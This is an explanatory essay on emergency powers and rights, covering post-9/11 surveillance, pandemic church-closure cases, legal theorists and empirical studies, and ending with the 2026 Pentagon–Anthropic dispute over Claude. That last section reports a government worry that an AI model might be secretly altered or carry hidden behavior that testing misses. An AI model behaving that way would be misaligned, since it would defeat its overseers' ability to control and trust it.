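In 2006 the FISA court secretly approved the bulk collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed six weeks after the attacks. Section 215 let the FBI demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and the court accepted that nearly all Americans' calling records were relevant. The public learned of this in June 2013 from Edward Snowden's leaks. Officials responded that NSA surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots.

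Two official reviews then examined the evidence, including classified files. A panel appointed by Barack Obama concluded in December 2013 that the phone records program "was not essential to preventing attacks". A month later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program made a concrete difference. In seven years the program had helped identify one previously unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI could have found him without it. Three of the board's five members also thought the program was illegal.

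The same board judged Section 702 valuable and found that it had helped uncover plots. Officials had cited the same list of successes to defend both programs. Before the reviews, neither the public nor most members of Congress could have known which program worked.

Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and let the agency request records from phone companies instead. The new system cost about $100 million over four years and gave the FBI new information only twice. The NSA shut it down in 2019, and Section 215 of the Patriot Act expired in March 2020.

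### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

Agencies may search Section 702 data for Americans' messages without a warrant, and the FBI did so improperly hundreds of thousands of times, as CyberScoop notes. Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In June 2026 another extension failed because of a dispute over warrants and Democrats' distrust of Donald Trump's temporary intelligence chief. Section 702 lapsed for the first time on June 12.

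Section 702 surveillance continued because orders already in effect last until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. The FISA court had reportedly approved a year of collection in March, so collection may continue until March 17, 2027, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) says that no court has tested this arrangement, which is true of the current law, but in 2008 the FISA court accepted similar wording when the temporary 2007 law expired.

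Before the lapse, House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that about 65 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on Section 702. A month after the lapse, Congress was in no hurry to renew the law. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Michigan Public that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any avoidable risk. The lapse is weak evidence of how dangerous losing the power would be, because the government has not lost it yet. Two Republican committee chairmen urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap. An order that bypassed FISA would raise the same legal problem as in 2001.

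### *Jacobson* and the pandemic

Governors imposed most COVID-19 restrictions under state public health laws, and their lawyers relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). During a smallpox epidemic, Cambridge had ordered adults to get vaccinated. Henning Jacobson, a pastor, refused and was fined five dollars. The Supreme Court upheld the fine by 7 to 2. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that judges should intervene only if a measure had "no real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly violated constitutional rights.

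*Jacobson* predates strict scrutiny and concerned only a small fine. Later judges stretched it beyond epidemics. In 1927 the Court cited it to uphold the forced sterilization of Carrie Buck, a young woman whom Virginia had labeled feeble-minded.

In May 2020 the Court refused, by 5 to 4, to block a California order limiting worship services to a quarter of a building's capacity, with a maximum of 100 people. Explaining his vote, Roberts cited *Jacobson* and wrote that elected officials need broad latitude amid medical uncertainty. He noted that California treated concerts, lectures and cinemas at least as strictly. Such gatherings, like services, keep people together for a long time, while shoppers come and go. Evidence for this reasoning included a choir practice in Washington State that March, after which 53 of the 61 people present became ill and two died.

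The Court's second refusal to intervene, in July, is harder to defend. Nevada limited worship services to 50 people but let casinos fill to half their capacity. The vote was 5 to 4, and the majority gave no reasons. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that officials deserve latitude when an emergency begins but must adjust their rules to the evidence as months pass.

### What changed in November 2020

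New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, limited religious services to 10 people in the areas with the most infections and 25 in the areas around them. Businesses he classed as essential, including acupuncturists and campgrounds, could admit as many people as they liked. On November 25, 2020, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to block these limits.

The majority did not mention *Jacobson*. It wrote that "even in a pandemic, the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten," and found that the rules singled out houses of worship, so strict scrutiny applied. Slowing the virus was "unquestionably a compelling interest", but the limits were not narrowly tailored. The state had not shown that the plaintiffs' services had spread the disease, and it could have tied the limits to the size of the building, since many of the churches seat hundreds.

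The Court's reasoning changed in two ways. Roberts had asked whether officials treated services like the activities that most resembled them, while the new majority objected that some secular businesses faced no such limits. The Court also stopped presuming that the government was right and made it justify the details, partly because officials knew far more by November about how the virus spread. But the result changed mainly because Amy Coney Barrett, who replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg after Ginsburg died in September, joined the four earlier dissenters. Roberts thought that New York's limits might well be unconstitutional, but saw no need to act because Cuomo had just eased them. The majority replied that he could restore them at any time. Sonia Sotomayor accused it of playing "a deadly game" by second-guessing health officials when more than 250,000 Americans had died.

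### Which powers outlasted their crises

The ratchet claim does much better after September 11 than after COVID-19.

| Power | Began | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State limits on worship and gatherings | 2020 | Ended; states lifted nearly all of them in 2021 |
| National COVID-19 emergency | 2020 | Ended in April 2023 |
| Border expulsions on health grounds | 2020 | Ended in May 2023, a year after health officials first tried to stop them |
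| Bulk collection of phone records | 2001 | Ended in 2015; the replacement closed in 2019 |
| Foreign surveillance without individual orders | 2001, by statute from 2007 | Renewed repeatedly; the law lapsed in June 2026, but collection continues |
| National emergency over the attacks | 2001 | Renewed every year until at least 2025 |
| Patriot Act surveillance powers with expiry dates | 2001 | Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent in 2006 |
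| Military detention under the 2001 authorization | 2001 | No expiry date; 15 men still at Guantánamo in July |

After COVID-19, more than half the states passed laws limiting the powers of health officials or governors, leaving some with less emergency authority than they had before the pandemic. In 2021 Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration expires after 21 days unless the legislature extends it.

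Counterterrorism powers may have outlasted pandemic rules because the rules burdened nearly everyone, who could see them and complain, whereas surveillance is secret and the detainees were foreigners without votes. Some of the powers may also have persisted because the terrorist threat did, while vaccines and immunity made the virus less deadly. But a lasting threat cannot explain bulk phone collection, which continued for 14 years without stopping a known attack. It ended after a leak, two critical reviews and an expiry date that made Congress vote. The surveillance powers that survived now have more checks than Bush's original program had.

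Critics of alarm about AI have begun to cite the pandemic as a warning. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI's dangers, and that rushed regulation is bad. Although some COVID-19 restrictions were badly designed or lasted too long, the disease was a real danger that killed more than a million Americans, so the comparison does not show that fears about AI are exaggerated.

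## Should rights hold in a crisis? The arguments on each side

The claim that a crisis does not suspend the Constitution can be interpreted in three ways, which lead to different results in court. Under all three, the Constitution is law, so an official who restricts a right needs a legal reason and cannot simply point to the danger. They differ on what should happen when the danger is real.

### The objection in three strengths

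The strictest view is that rights never yield. If officials may override a right whenever enough people would benefit, the argument goes, the right adds nothing to an ordinary weighing of benefits and harms. A crisis makes the benefit of overriding a right much larger but changes nothing else, so no crisis can justify it.

A few prohibitions are absolute. The United Nations Convention against Torture, which the United States ratified in 1994, allows no exception for war or any other emergency. Absolute rights to liberty and property are harder to defend. Few people think a health officer does wrong by keeping a man with infectious tuberculosis off a plane. Many philosophers who believe in rights also accept a threshold of harm beyond which even a strong right gives way. They struggle to say where that threshold lies, and absolutists can fairly reply that a frightened government will always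 think it has been reached. American law does not treat every right as absolute, since the Constitution allows habeas corpus to be suspended during a rebellion or invasion when public safety requires it.

A more lawyerly version of the argument is that rights yield only where the Constitution allows it. People who write a few crisis exceptions into a constitution presumably mean to exclude others. If the country needs another exception, it can amend the Constitution, so neither presidents nor judges may add one.

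Canaparo and Larkin support this reading with constitutional provisions that cover grave situations without granting special powers. Even a treaty that ends a war needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, and Congress decides who takes over if the presidency and vice presidency are both vacant. They answer the complaint that Congress is too slow by pointing out that it declared war on Japan one day after Pearl Harbor. They also argue that a danger everyone can see coming is not an emergency, because Congress has time to deal with it. That is a good answer if legislators use the time, but it helps less if they fail to agree for years as the danger grows and then have only a week left.

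In the mildest version of the argument, rights and the ordinary legal test both stay fully in force in a crisis, but courts consider the danger as one of the facts when they apply the test. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in 2020 about New York's limits on worship. The weak point is the fact-finding, because a strict test protects nobody if judges take the government's word for the danger, as they did in *Korematsu*.

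The versions lead to different results for an order that stops a wartime newspaper from printing a troopship's sailing date, an order Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes thought nobody would question. Someone who thinks rights never yield must call the order a violation. Someone who allows only written exceptions probably must too, since the First Amendment has none for war. Someone who treats danger as one of the facts of the case can uphold the order, because the harm is specific and days away. Most people's intuitions favor upholding it, which is the best argument for the mildest version.

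### "Emergency does not create power"

Hughes also wrote the sentence that critics of emergency measures quote most, in the 1934 U.S. Supreme Court case *Blaisdell*. The case concerned a Minnesota law, passed at the worst of the Depression, that let judges extend the deadline for buying back foreclosed property, though never beyond May 1, 1935. The Blaisdells had fallen behind on their mortgage, and in May 1932 the lender foreclosed and bought the Minneapolis building where they lived. State law already gave them one year to buy it back. The new law passed shortly before that year ran out, and they got an extension on condition that they paid $40 a month, the fair rental value. The lender objected that the Constitution forbids states to pass laws "impairing the Obligation of Contracts".

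Hughes wrote that "emergency does not create power" or remove the limits on it, but that it "may furnish the occasion for the exercise of power" a government already has. He said some clauses are so specific that no crisis can affect them. A state may not have a third senator, for example, however dire its situation. Judges have to work out what the more general clauses cover, and he put the contract clause in this group. The Court upheld the law by 5 to 4.

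The famous sentence comes from a case that the government won. It rules out claims like Truman's, that danger alone gives a president authority, but a government that has authority can still argue that the danger makes using it reasonable.

Hughes set conditions, however. The lender kept its title and interest and received the property's rental value, and a judge set the terms. The law could not validly outlast the emergency, and a court could always review whether the emergency still existed. Very few of the American measures that people defend by citing *Blaisdell* would meet all these conditions.

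Justice George Sutherland, dissenting in *Home Building & Loan Assn. v. Blaisdell*, warned that the decision could lead to "gradual but ever-advancing encroachments" on contracts. He also had a strong historical argument. After the Revolution, states had passed laws in hard times to help debtors escape their creditors, and the drafters wrote the contract clause to stop them. A depression therefore seems a poor reason to relax the clause. Hughes, writing for the majority, told the same history but concluded only that it did not fix the clause's exact scope.

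Sutherland's prediction came partly true. Since the early 1940s the Court has rarely struck down a law under the contract clause, in good times or bad. Supporters of the mildest version tend to overlook this drawback. Judges who take danger into account when applying a general clause may read that clause more loosely from then on.

### Schmitt and Rossiter: setting the law aside

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist, argued that law cannot control how a state responds to a crisis. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in *Political Theology* (1922). He reasoned that every rule assumes normal conditions, and that no drafter can list in advance all the crises that might destroy a state, or what officials would have to do to survive them. When one comes, somebody must decide that it has come and what to do about it. In his view, whoever makes that decision is the real ruler, whatever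 the constitution says about limited powers.

Schmitt joined the Nazi party in 1933 and publicly defended Hitler's political murders the following year. His politics do not refute his argument, but the argument shows at most that law cannot specify in advance what to do in a crisis. Law can still set who decides, for how long, and who may overrule them. Truman gave the steel mills back when the Court ruled against him. Schmitt could answer that Truman merely chose to obey, and that Lincoln, facing a worse crisis, ignored Chief Justice Taney. But Schmitt would then be conceding that officials often keep to the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations around the world and classed 115 as unlawful, so more than 85 percent apparently respected the constitution. Some of that compliance took little restraint, since a loose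 constitution is easy to obey.

Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist, wanted to preserve constitutional government but thought that its normal limits sometimes had to be relaxed. In *Constitutional Dictatorship* (1948), he argued that a system built for peacetime, with divided powers and slow procedures, cannot fight a great war or put down a rebellion. He concluded that in a crisis the government must have more power and the people fewer rights until the crisis ends. His model was the early Roman Republic, where a dictator took command at the Senate's request and held office for at most six months.

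Rossiter listed eleven conditions for a legitimate dictatorship. Under these, the person who will hold the power must not decide whether to begin the dictatorship or when to end it. Every measure must aim at restoring the old order, and no change may be permanent.

Rossiter never explained convincingly who would enforce the conditions once the dictator had the army. Sulla took the Roman dictatorship in 82 BC without a time limit, and Caesar eventually held it for life. American law does not meet even the basic conditions, because the National Emergencies Act lets the president both declare an emergency and renew it. In a forthcoming chapter, law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin call many American emergency powers "near-blank checks" (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*, 2026).

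### Posner and Vermeule: trading liberty for security

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made the fullest modern case for judicial deference in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that once a government has adopted every policy that improves both security and liberty, it can get more of one only by giving up some of the other. When a threat grows, security becomes worth more, so in their view the government should give up some liberty for it rather than keep its peacetime policies.

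Posner and Vermeule's second step is to argue that the executive should pick the balance, because it has the intelligence reports and can act quickly and in secret, while judges are slow and know less. This argument holds even if presidents decide badly, as long as judges would not decide better, and they think a crisis widens the executive's advantage. They also doubt the ratchet, pointing out that American liberties recovered after most wars. Defenders of deference often add that courts must not turn the Bill of Rights into a "suicide pact". Epstein, Ho and colleagues, in *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, trace the phrase to a 1949 dissent by Robert Jackson, who had refused to approve the army's orders in *Korematsu*.

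A government has to trade liberty for security only after it has used every measure that adds security without reducing liberty, and governments in a panic often have not. Two official reviews found that the bulk collection of phone records reduced privacy and added almost no security. Describing the trade-off as one society choosing its balance is also misleading, because some people gain and others lose. In 1942 most Americans felt safer, while Japanese Americans lost their homes. A majority will overuse measures that burden only other people.

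The executive's greater knowledge helps a court only if the executive shares it. In 1944 the government's lawyers withheld facts that undercut the general's claims. Posner and Vermeule could reply that judges who demanded more evidence might have received more false evidence. That is possible, but Justice Murphy recognized the flaws in the army's report even without the withheld facts.

### Gross and Jefferson: breaking the law openly

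Oren Gross, a law professor, worried that accommodating emergencies corrupts the law, because a rule that judges stretch in a crisis stays stretched in ordinary years. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003) he proposed leaving the Constitution unchanged and having officials who believe they must violate it to prevent a catastrophe do so and admit it. The public could then punish them through prosecutions, lawsuits, impeachment or lost elections, or forgive them through pardons, acquittals or laws that protect them from liability. Because officials could not know in advance how the public would respond, they would have a reason to hold back unless the danger was grave.

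Thomas Jefferson described something similar in a September 1810 letter to John Colvin, a newspaper editor. He wrote that obeying written law is a high duty but saving the country is "of higher obligation", because a country lost through strict obedience loses its laws as well. An officer who goes beyond the law must judge the necessity "at his own peril" and trust the country to judge him fairly. Jefferson did not extend this to minor officials, or to cases where there was time to follow the law. He also had a personal interest in the argument, since Colvin was helping General James Wilkinson, who had arrested supposed allies of Aaron Burr in New Orleans and defied writs of habeas corpus while Jefferson was president.

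Gross's proposal has an advantage over judicial deference, because officials who openly admit to acting outside the law set no precedent. If the army had removed Japanese Americans and then admitted it had broken the law and asked forgiveness, the Supreme Court would not have created the precedent that Justice Jackson, dissenting in Korematsu, compared to a "loaded weapon."

But officials rarely admit to breaking the law. Lincoln came close to admitting it about his enlargement of the army, but not about his suspension of habeas corpus, and George W. Bush kept his wiretapping secret. Ratification is also a poor test of whether a measure was justified, because the people voting on it are usually the ones the measure was meant to protect. Congress approved Lincoln's military orders after the fact and gave legal immunity to the phone companies that had helped with the wiretapping. If officials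 were allowed to break the law openly and then seek approval, they could come to expect forgiveness.

### Ackerman's rising votes

Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional scholar at Yale, thought that the public would demand extraordinary measures after every major terrorist attack, and that Congress should write the limits while people were calm. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) he proposed a statute under which the president could act alone for a week or two after an attack. A majority in Congress could then extend the emergency for two months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent, the one after that 70, and every later one 80.

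Under Ackerman's proposal, the government could detain suspects during an emergency for about 45 days on less evidence than a court would normally require, but it would have to compensate the innocent people it held. Opposition members would control the oversight committees. The government could use these powers only after an actual attack, not after a warning of one.

The rising vote requirements in Ackerman's plan deal directly with the ratchet. Today the president and 34 senators can keep an emergency going, whereas under his plan 21 senators could end it. People who expect long crises worry that those senators could end a needed power while the danger was as bad as ever, or demand favors for keeping it. Ackerman accepted this risk partly because he thought terrorists could shock the country but not conquer it. His plan is much less suited to a danger that might destroy the country the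 first time it appeared, because his trigger would come too late.

Civil libertarians, on the other side, object that the government would detain many innocent people, as Ackerman admitted, and that an 80 percent vote does not strengthen the evidence against any one of them.

### Chachko and Linos: "Emergency Powers for Good"

All of these writers assume that the purpose of emergency power is to get back to normal. Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, of Berkeley Law School, point out that governments increasingly use crises to make lasting changes. Their *William & Mary Law Review* article "Emergency Powers for Good" proposes a test that would let courts accept a few such measures. The usual test requires a measure to be necessary and proportionate to the crisis. A measure that transforms society can never pass it, so they would instead require that the measure have broad support across party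 lines and not fall more heavily on vulnerable groups, even indirectly.

Chachko and Linos, in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, stress that few uses of emergency powers would pass their test. Of the three American cases they examine in detail, Trump's border wall and Biden's student debt plan fail. The 2008 rescue of the car industry passes because George W. Bush, President-elect Barack Obama and, they say, the leadership of both parties supported it. Measures that pass would still be subject to time limits and ordinary constitutional rules.

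Schmidt and Kimbrell reply in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, written for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, that a crisis creates artificial agreement. Frightened people support measures they would normally distrust, critics fear looking disloyal, and the measure stays in force after the mood has passed. Schmidt and Kimbrell also dispute the one American success, Bush's bailout of the carmakers. The Senate had voted down a bailout, many Republicans opposed it, and Congress had meant the money Bush used for financial institutions. Under Jackson's scheme in the steel case, Bush's power was at its weakest. They add that the Constitution already has a way to measure consensus, which is passing a law.

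Chachko and Linos answer that the second requirement guards against agreement born of fear. The removal of Japanese Americans, which almost no politician opposed, would have failed that requirement. On the car industry, though, the critics have the better argument. A test that counts the agreement of party leaders and ignores a failed Senate vote is easier to meet than the requirements for passing ordinary legislation, although its designers say it is harder. Time limits also do little when a measure is meant to make permanent changes.

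### What researchers have measured

Researchers have tested some of the claims these arguments make about how courts and governments behave. In *The Supreme Court During Crisis* (2005), Epstein, Ho and colleagues assembled all 3,344 rights and liberties cases that the Supreme Court decided in its 1941 to 2001 terms, 23 percent of which it heard during a war. Comparing wartime and peacetime cases directly would be misleading, because the Court was more liberal in most of the war years. The researchers therefore matched each wartime case with peacetime cases that resembled it in the ideology of the justices, the lower court's ruling, the date, and the amount of press coverage.

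In cases that had nothing to do with the war, people claiming a violation of their rights were about 10 percentage points less likely to win while a war was on. Estimates ranged from 7 to 16 points, depending on the matching method. This is a large drop, since such people won about half of all their cases. The drop was clearest in the Second World War and small during Vietnam, and it appeared in cases about free speech, criminal procedure and discrimination.

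Surprisingly, the researchers found no effect in the 134 cases that arose from a war when they compared those the justices heard during the fighting with those they heard after it. They suggest that in war cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead ask whether Congress authorized what the president did. The steel case and *Hamdan* fit that explanation. The most liberal Courts were about 15 points more likely to favor rights in ordinary cases, but the justices' ideology made no detectable difference in war cases, which also fits. Epstein and her colleagues concede that they built the explanation from the same data, so the data cannot confirm it.

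The lack of a measured effect in war cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there are so few of these cases. The margin of error in the matched comparisons is more than 20 points either way, so they could have missed an effect as large as the one in ordinary cases. The study does establish that wartime losses reach people with no connection to the war. Epstein and colleagues advise judges to give wartime rulings less weight in ordinary cases, which would address Sutherland's worry more easily than Gross's plan.

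Other researchers studied cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government was a party. In cases about statutes that most directly involved the president, justices were 15 percentage points more likely to side with the government during wars. The researchers found no difference in constitutional cases. War may therefore help presidents most in cases about what Congress has allowed.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) found evidence against Rossiter's claim that concentrated power works. In *Emergencies*, they studied natural disasters between 1990 and 2011 in up to 122 countries, and scored each constitution on how easily the government could declare an emergency and how many powers it then gained. After allowing for the number of people affected, population, income and type of government, they found that the more powers a constitution offered, the more people died. The power to suspend rights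 accounted for most of this. They think the most likely reason is that governments use disasters as a pretext to strengthen themselves.

That explanation is doubtful because the pattern was the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, and unused powers cannot have caused deaths. Perhaps countries whose constitutions grant broad emergency powers are also badly governed in ways the researchers could not measure. Rossiter expected such powers to save lives, but the data show no sign that they did. The data cover floods and earthquakes, and the results might be different in a war.

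Some evidence supports the worry that emergency powers do lasting damage. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney 2019) followed 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, put the figure at 75 percent for the same number of countries and the same years, so the estimate depends on the statistical method. It is also unclear whether emergencies cause the erosion, because a leader who already means to dismantle a democracy will find an emergency useful. The earlier paper describes emergencies as a possible symptom of a sick democracy as well as something that may speed its decline.

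### Ten alarms, one of them real

A small calculation shows what people who let danger count have to assume. Every number in it is invented for illustration.

Suppose a government hears ten alarms over some years. They look equally serious at the time, but only one is real, and the threat behind it will do 100 units of harm if nobody acts. Officials could answer every alarm with an emergency measure that prevents 60 percent of that harm, but each use does 5 units of harm through lost liberty, lost business and mistakes. They could instead use a milder measure that prevents 40 percent and does 1 unit of harm per use. Or they could hold a quick hearing before each use of the emergency measure. The hearing would weed out six of the nine false alarms, but the delay would cut the harm prevented from 60 to 55 percent.

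| Response | Total cost | Harm prevented | Net gain | Net gain if the real danger is extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder measure, ten times | 10 | 40 | 30 | 399,990 |
| Emergency measure, ten times | 50 | 60 | 10 | 599,950 |
| Emergency measure after hearings, four times | 20 | 55 | 35 | 549,980 |

In an ordinary disaster, using the emergency measure every time would produce a net gain of 10 units, so officials could truthfully say that it did more good than harm, but the milder measure would have gained 30. The emergency measure prevented 20 more units of harm than the milder one but caused 40 more. Judges make roughly this comparison when they ask whether a measure is narrowly tailored. The hearings are also worthwhile, because acting on nine false alarms does a lot of harm.

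The last column replaces the 100 units with 1,000,000, as a stand-in for human extinction. Some philosophers would use a far larger number, since extinction also prevents every future life. With 1,000,000 units, the other harms barely affect the totals, and the emergency measure beats the milder one by about 200,000 units. Holding hearings first also looks like a mistake, because the delay does more harm than all the false alarms together. It would be better to act at once and hold the hearing immediately afterward, as the Supreme Court allowed for rotten food in 1908.

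The emergency measure would be worth using even if only one alarm in 10,000 were real. That is troubling, because almost any claim of extinction risk would then justify almost any measure. Judge Warren reasoned similarly when he barred publication of the hydrogen bomb article. In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) fears that talk of AI catastrophe will make emergency powers routine before any emergency occurs.

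The extinction result depends on the emergency measure being more effective than the milder one. If its effectiveness were 39 percent instead of 60, it would be worse than the milder measure by about 10,000 units, roughly two hundred times the harm done by using it. It could easily fall short in this way. A government that seizes a dangerous technology may drive the work abroad or into hiding. People who know about a hazard may stop reporting it if a report leads to a shutdown, and a public that has been through nine false alarms may ignore the tenth alarm. When extinction is at stake, even a tiny difference in effectiveness outweighs every other harm, and that difference can favor either measure.

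Abuse can also change the result. Suppose each use of the emergency measure carries a 5 percent chance of permanent dictatorship, and that this would be half as bad as extinction. Over ten uses, the chance of dictatorship rises to about 40 percent, which cancels the emergency measure's whole advantage over the milder one. Five percent is probably far too high for a stable democracy, but nobody knows the real figure, and Lührmann and Rooney's results are a reason not to assume it is zero.

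Someone who thinks that rights never yield will reject the table, because it counts a violated right as a loss of 5 units. Someone who allows only the Constitution's own exceptions may accept the arithmetic but will want it done by Congress or through the amendment process. For a judge who takes danger into account, the most important numbers are the 60 percent and the 40 percent, which describe the measures rather than the danger. A government can have excellent secret evidence that a danger is real but no evidence that its measure would work, as the US government did when it collected Americans' phone records after a real attack.

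## The US government's orders to Anthropic in 2026

In 2026 the federal government used laws on exports and sabotaged equipment against a single American AI company, Anthropic, and threatened to use a law on wartime production. Unlike most standby statutes, these laws do not require the president to declare a national emergency first. Officials cited national security, acted within days, and gave the company no hearing beforehand.

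### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months, gave it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. The terms of use for the military always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine rather than a person decides to kill. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

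In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon answered that the law already limits what soldiers may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. This was a reasonable position for a buyer, since most arms makers do not choose the targets.

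On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon, its contractors and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because they implied that Claude was both a danger to the military and essential to it.

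### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. Its power to seize property, which Truman's lawyers found too cumbersome in the steel case, lapsed in 1953, but its power to set priorities remains in force. That power lets the president require a company to accept an order he considers necessary for national defense and to fill it before its other orders. Willfully refusing is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The law also protects the company if other customers sue over late deliveries. The Pentagon places about 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly for ordinary parts and materials.

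The Act most clearly applies when the government wants more of something a company already sells, or wants it sooner. It would easily cover an order for the existing Claude, with delivery ahead of other customers' orders. Whether the president can dictate the terms of sale is much less clear. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale". Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were established terms, because they had applied to the Pentagon for two years. The government could have replied that Anthropic negotiated different terms with different customers, so none were established, and that a department's rules cannot narrow a power Congress gave the president.

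An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would have been harder to defend. It would have required Anthropic to make a new product, and the Act excludes "contracts of employment", so the government could not have forced any particular researcher to do the work. Anthropic could also have claimed that the order compelled speech, though no court has decided whether the rulings that treat source code as speech apply to training a model. Hegseth never invoked the Act, so no judge has had to rule on these questions.

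Presidents have stretched the Act before. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026), written for the Cato Institute, describes how administrations of both parties turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. Joe Biden applied the Act to AI in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which relied on its power to collect information about industry. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained models above a very high threshold of computing power, how they protected those models from theft, and what their safety tests found. Critics objected that Congress had meant the Act to secure supplies, and the government was not buying anything. Supporters could answer that officials cannot plan for national defense without knowing what industry can make, and that a reporting requirement does not stop anyone from working. Donald Trump rescinded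 the order on his first day back in office in 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished its rule for regular reports.

### The designation

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. Read literally, this barred defense contractors from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

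On Monday, March 2, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote a four-page memo arguing that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's lines. He added that the risk had grown because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their continuing contract talks, writing, "I think we are very close here."

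The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of them in different courts. The 2010 statute is about adversaries who sabotage the military's sensitive computer systems. The 2018 statute covers federal purchasing more widely and includes the risk of sabotage by "any person". Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules but chose a rarely used statute.

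### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled against the government on nearly every claim on August 27. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

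The government's lawyers argued that it had acted only because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that a refusal is not speech. Lin found that the record suggested otherwise. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth first raised the designation after the dispute reached the press. His announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The government also said in a filing that it would have feared hidden changes to Claude whatever the contract said. Lin took this as an admission that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have saved Anthropic, though it could also mean that officials had by then lost trust in the company for several reasons.

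She also checked whether the claimed danger was real, which the courts in *Hirabayashi* and *Korematsu* had not done. Anthropic swore that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. That worry has some basis, since testing can miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions. But the government conceded that it applies to every AI supplier, and the Pentagon decides when to install each new version.

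Lin also held that the government had violated due process. The government may skip a prior hearing when it shows urgency, such as when a suspected terrorist group could move its money out of reach, but it showed none here. Hegseth also had to consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, and the record contained no sign that he had. No statute authorized his ban on all commerce between contractors and Anthropic, and the government did not defend it.

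Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had no constitutional or statutory power to order agencies to stop using its products. Lin cited the steel seizure case but found that the company had made the argument only in passing. Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, which weakens Thayer's (2026) main objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer, who filed a brief for the government in the parallel case, argues that the military cannot plan around a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That is a good reason for the military to change suppliers, but not for making the housing finance agency stop using Claude too.

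On April 8, three appeals judges in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 statute while the case continued, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. They wrote in the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), that Anthropic's refusal prompted the designation, whereas Lin blamed the company's public criticism.

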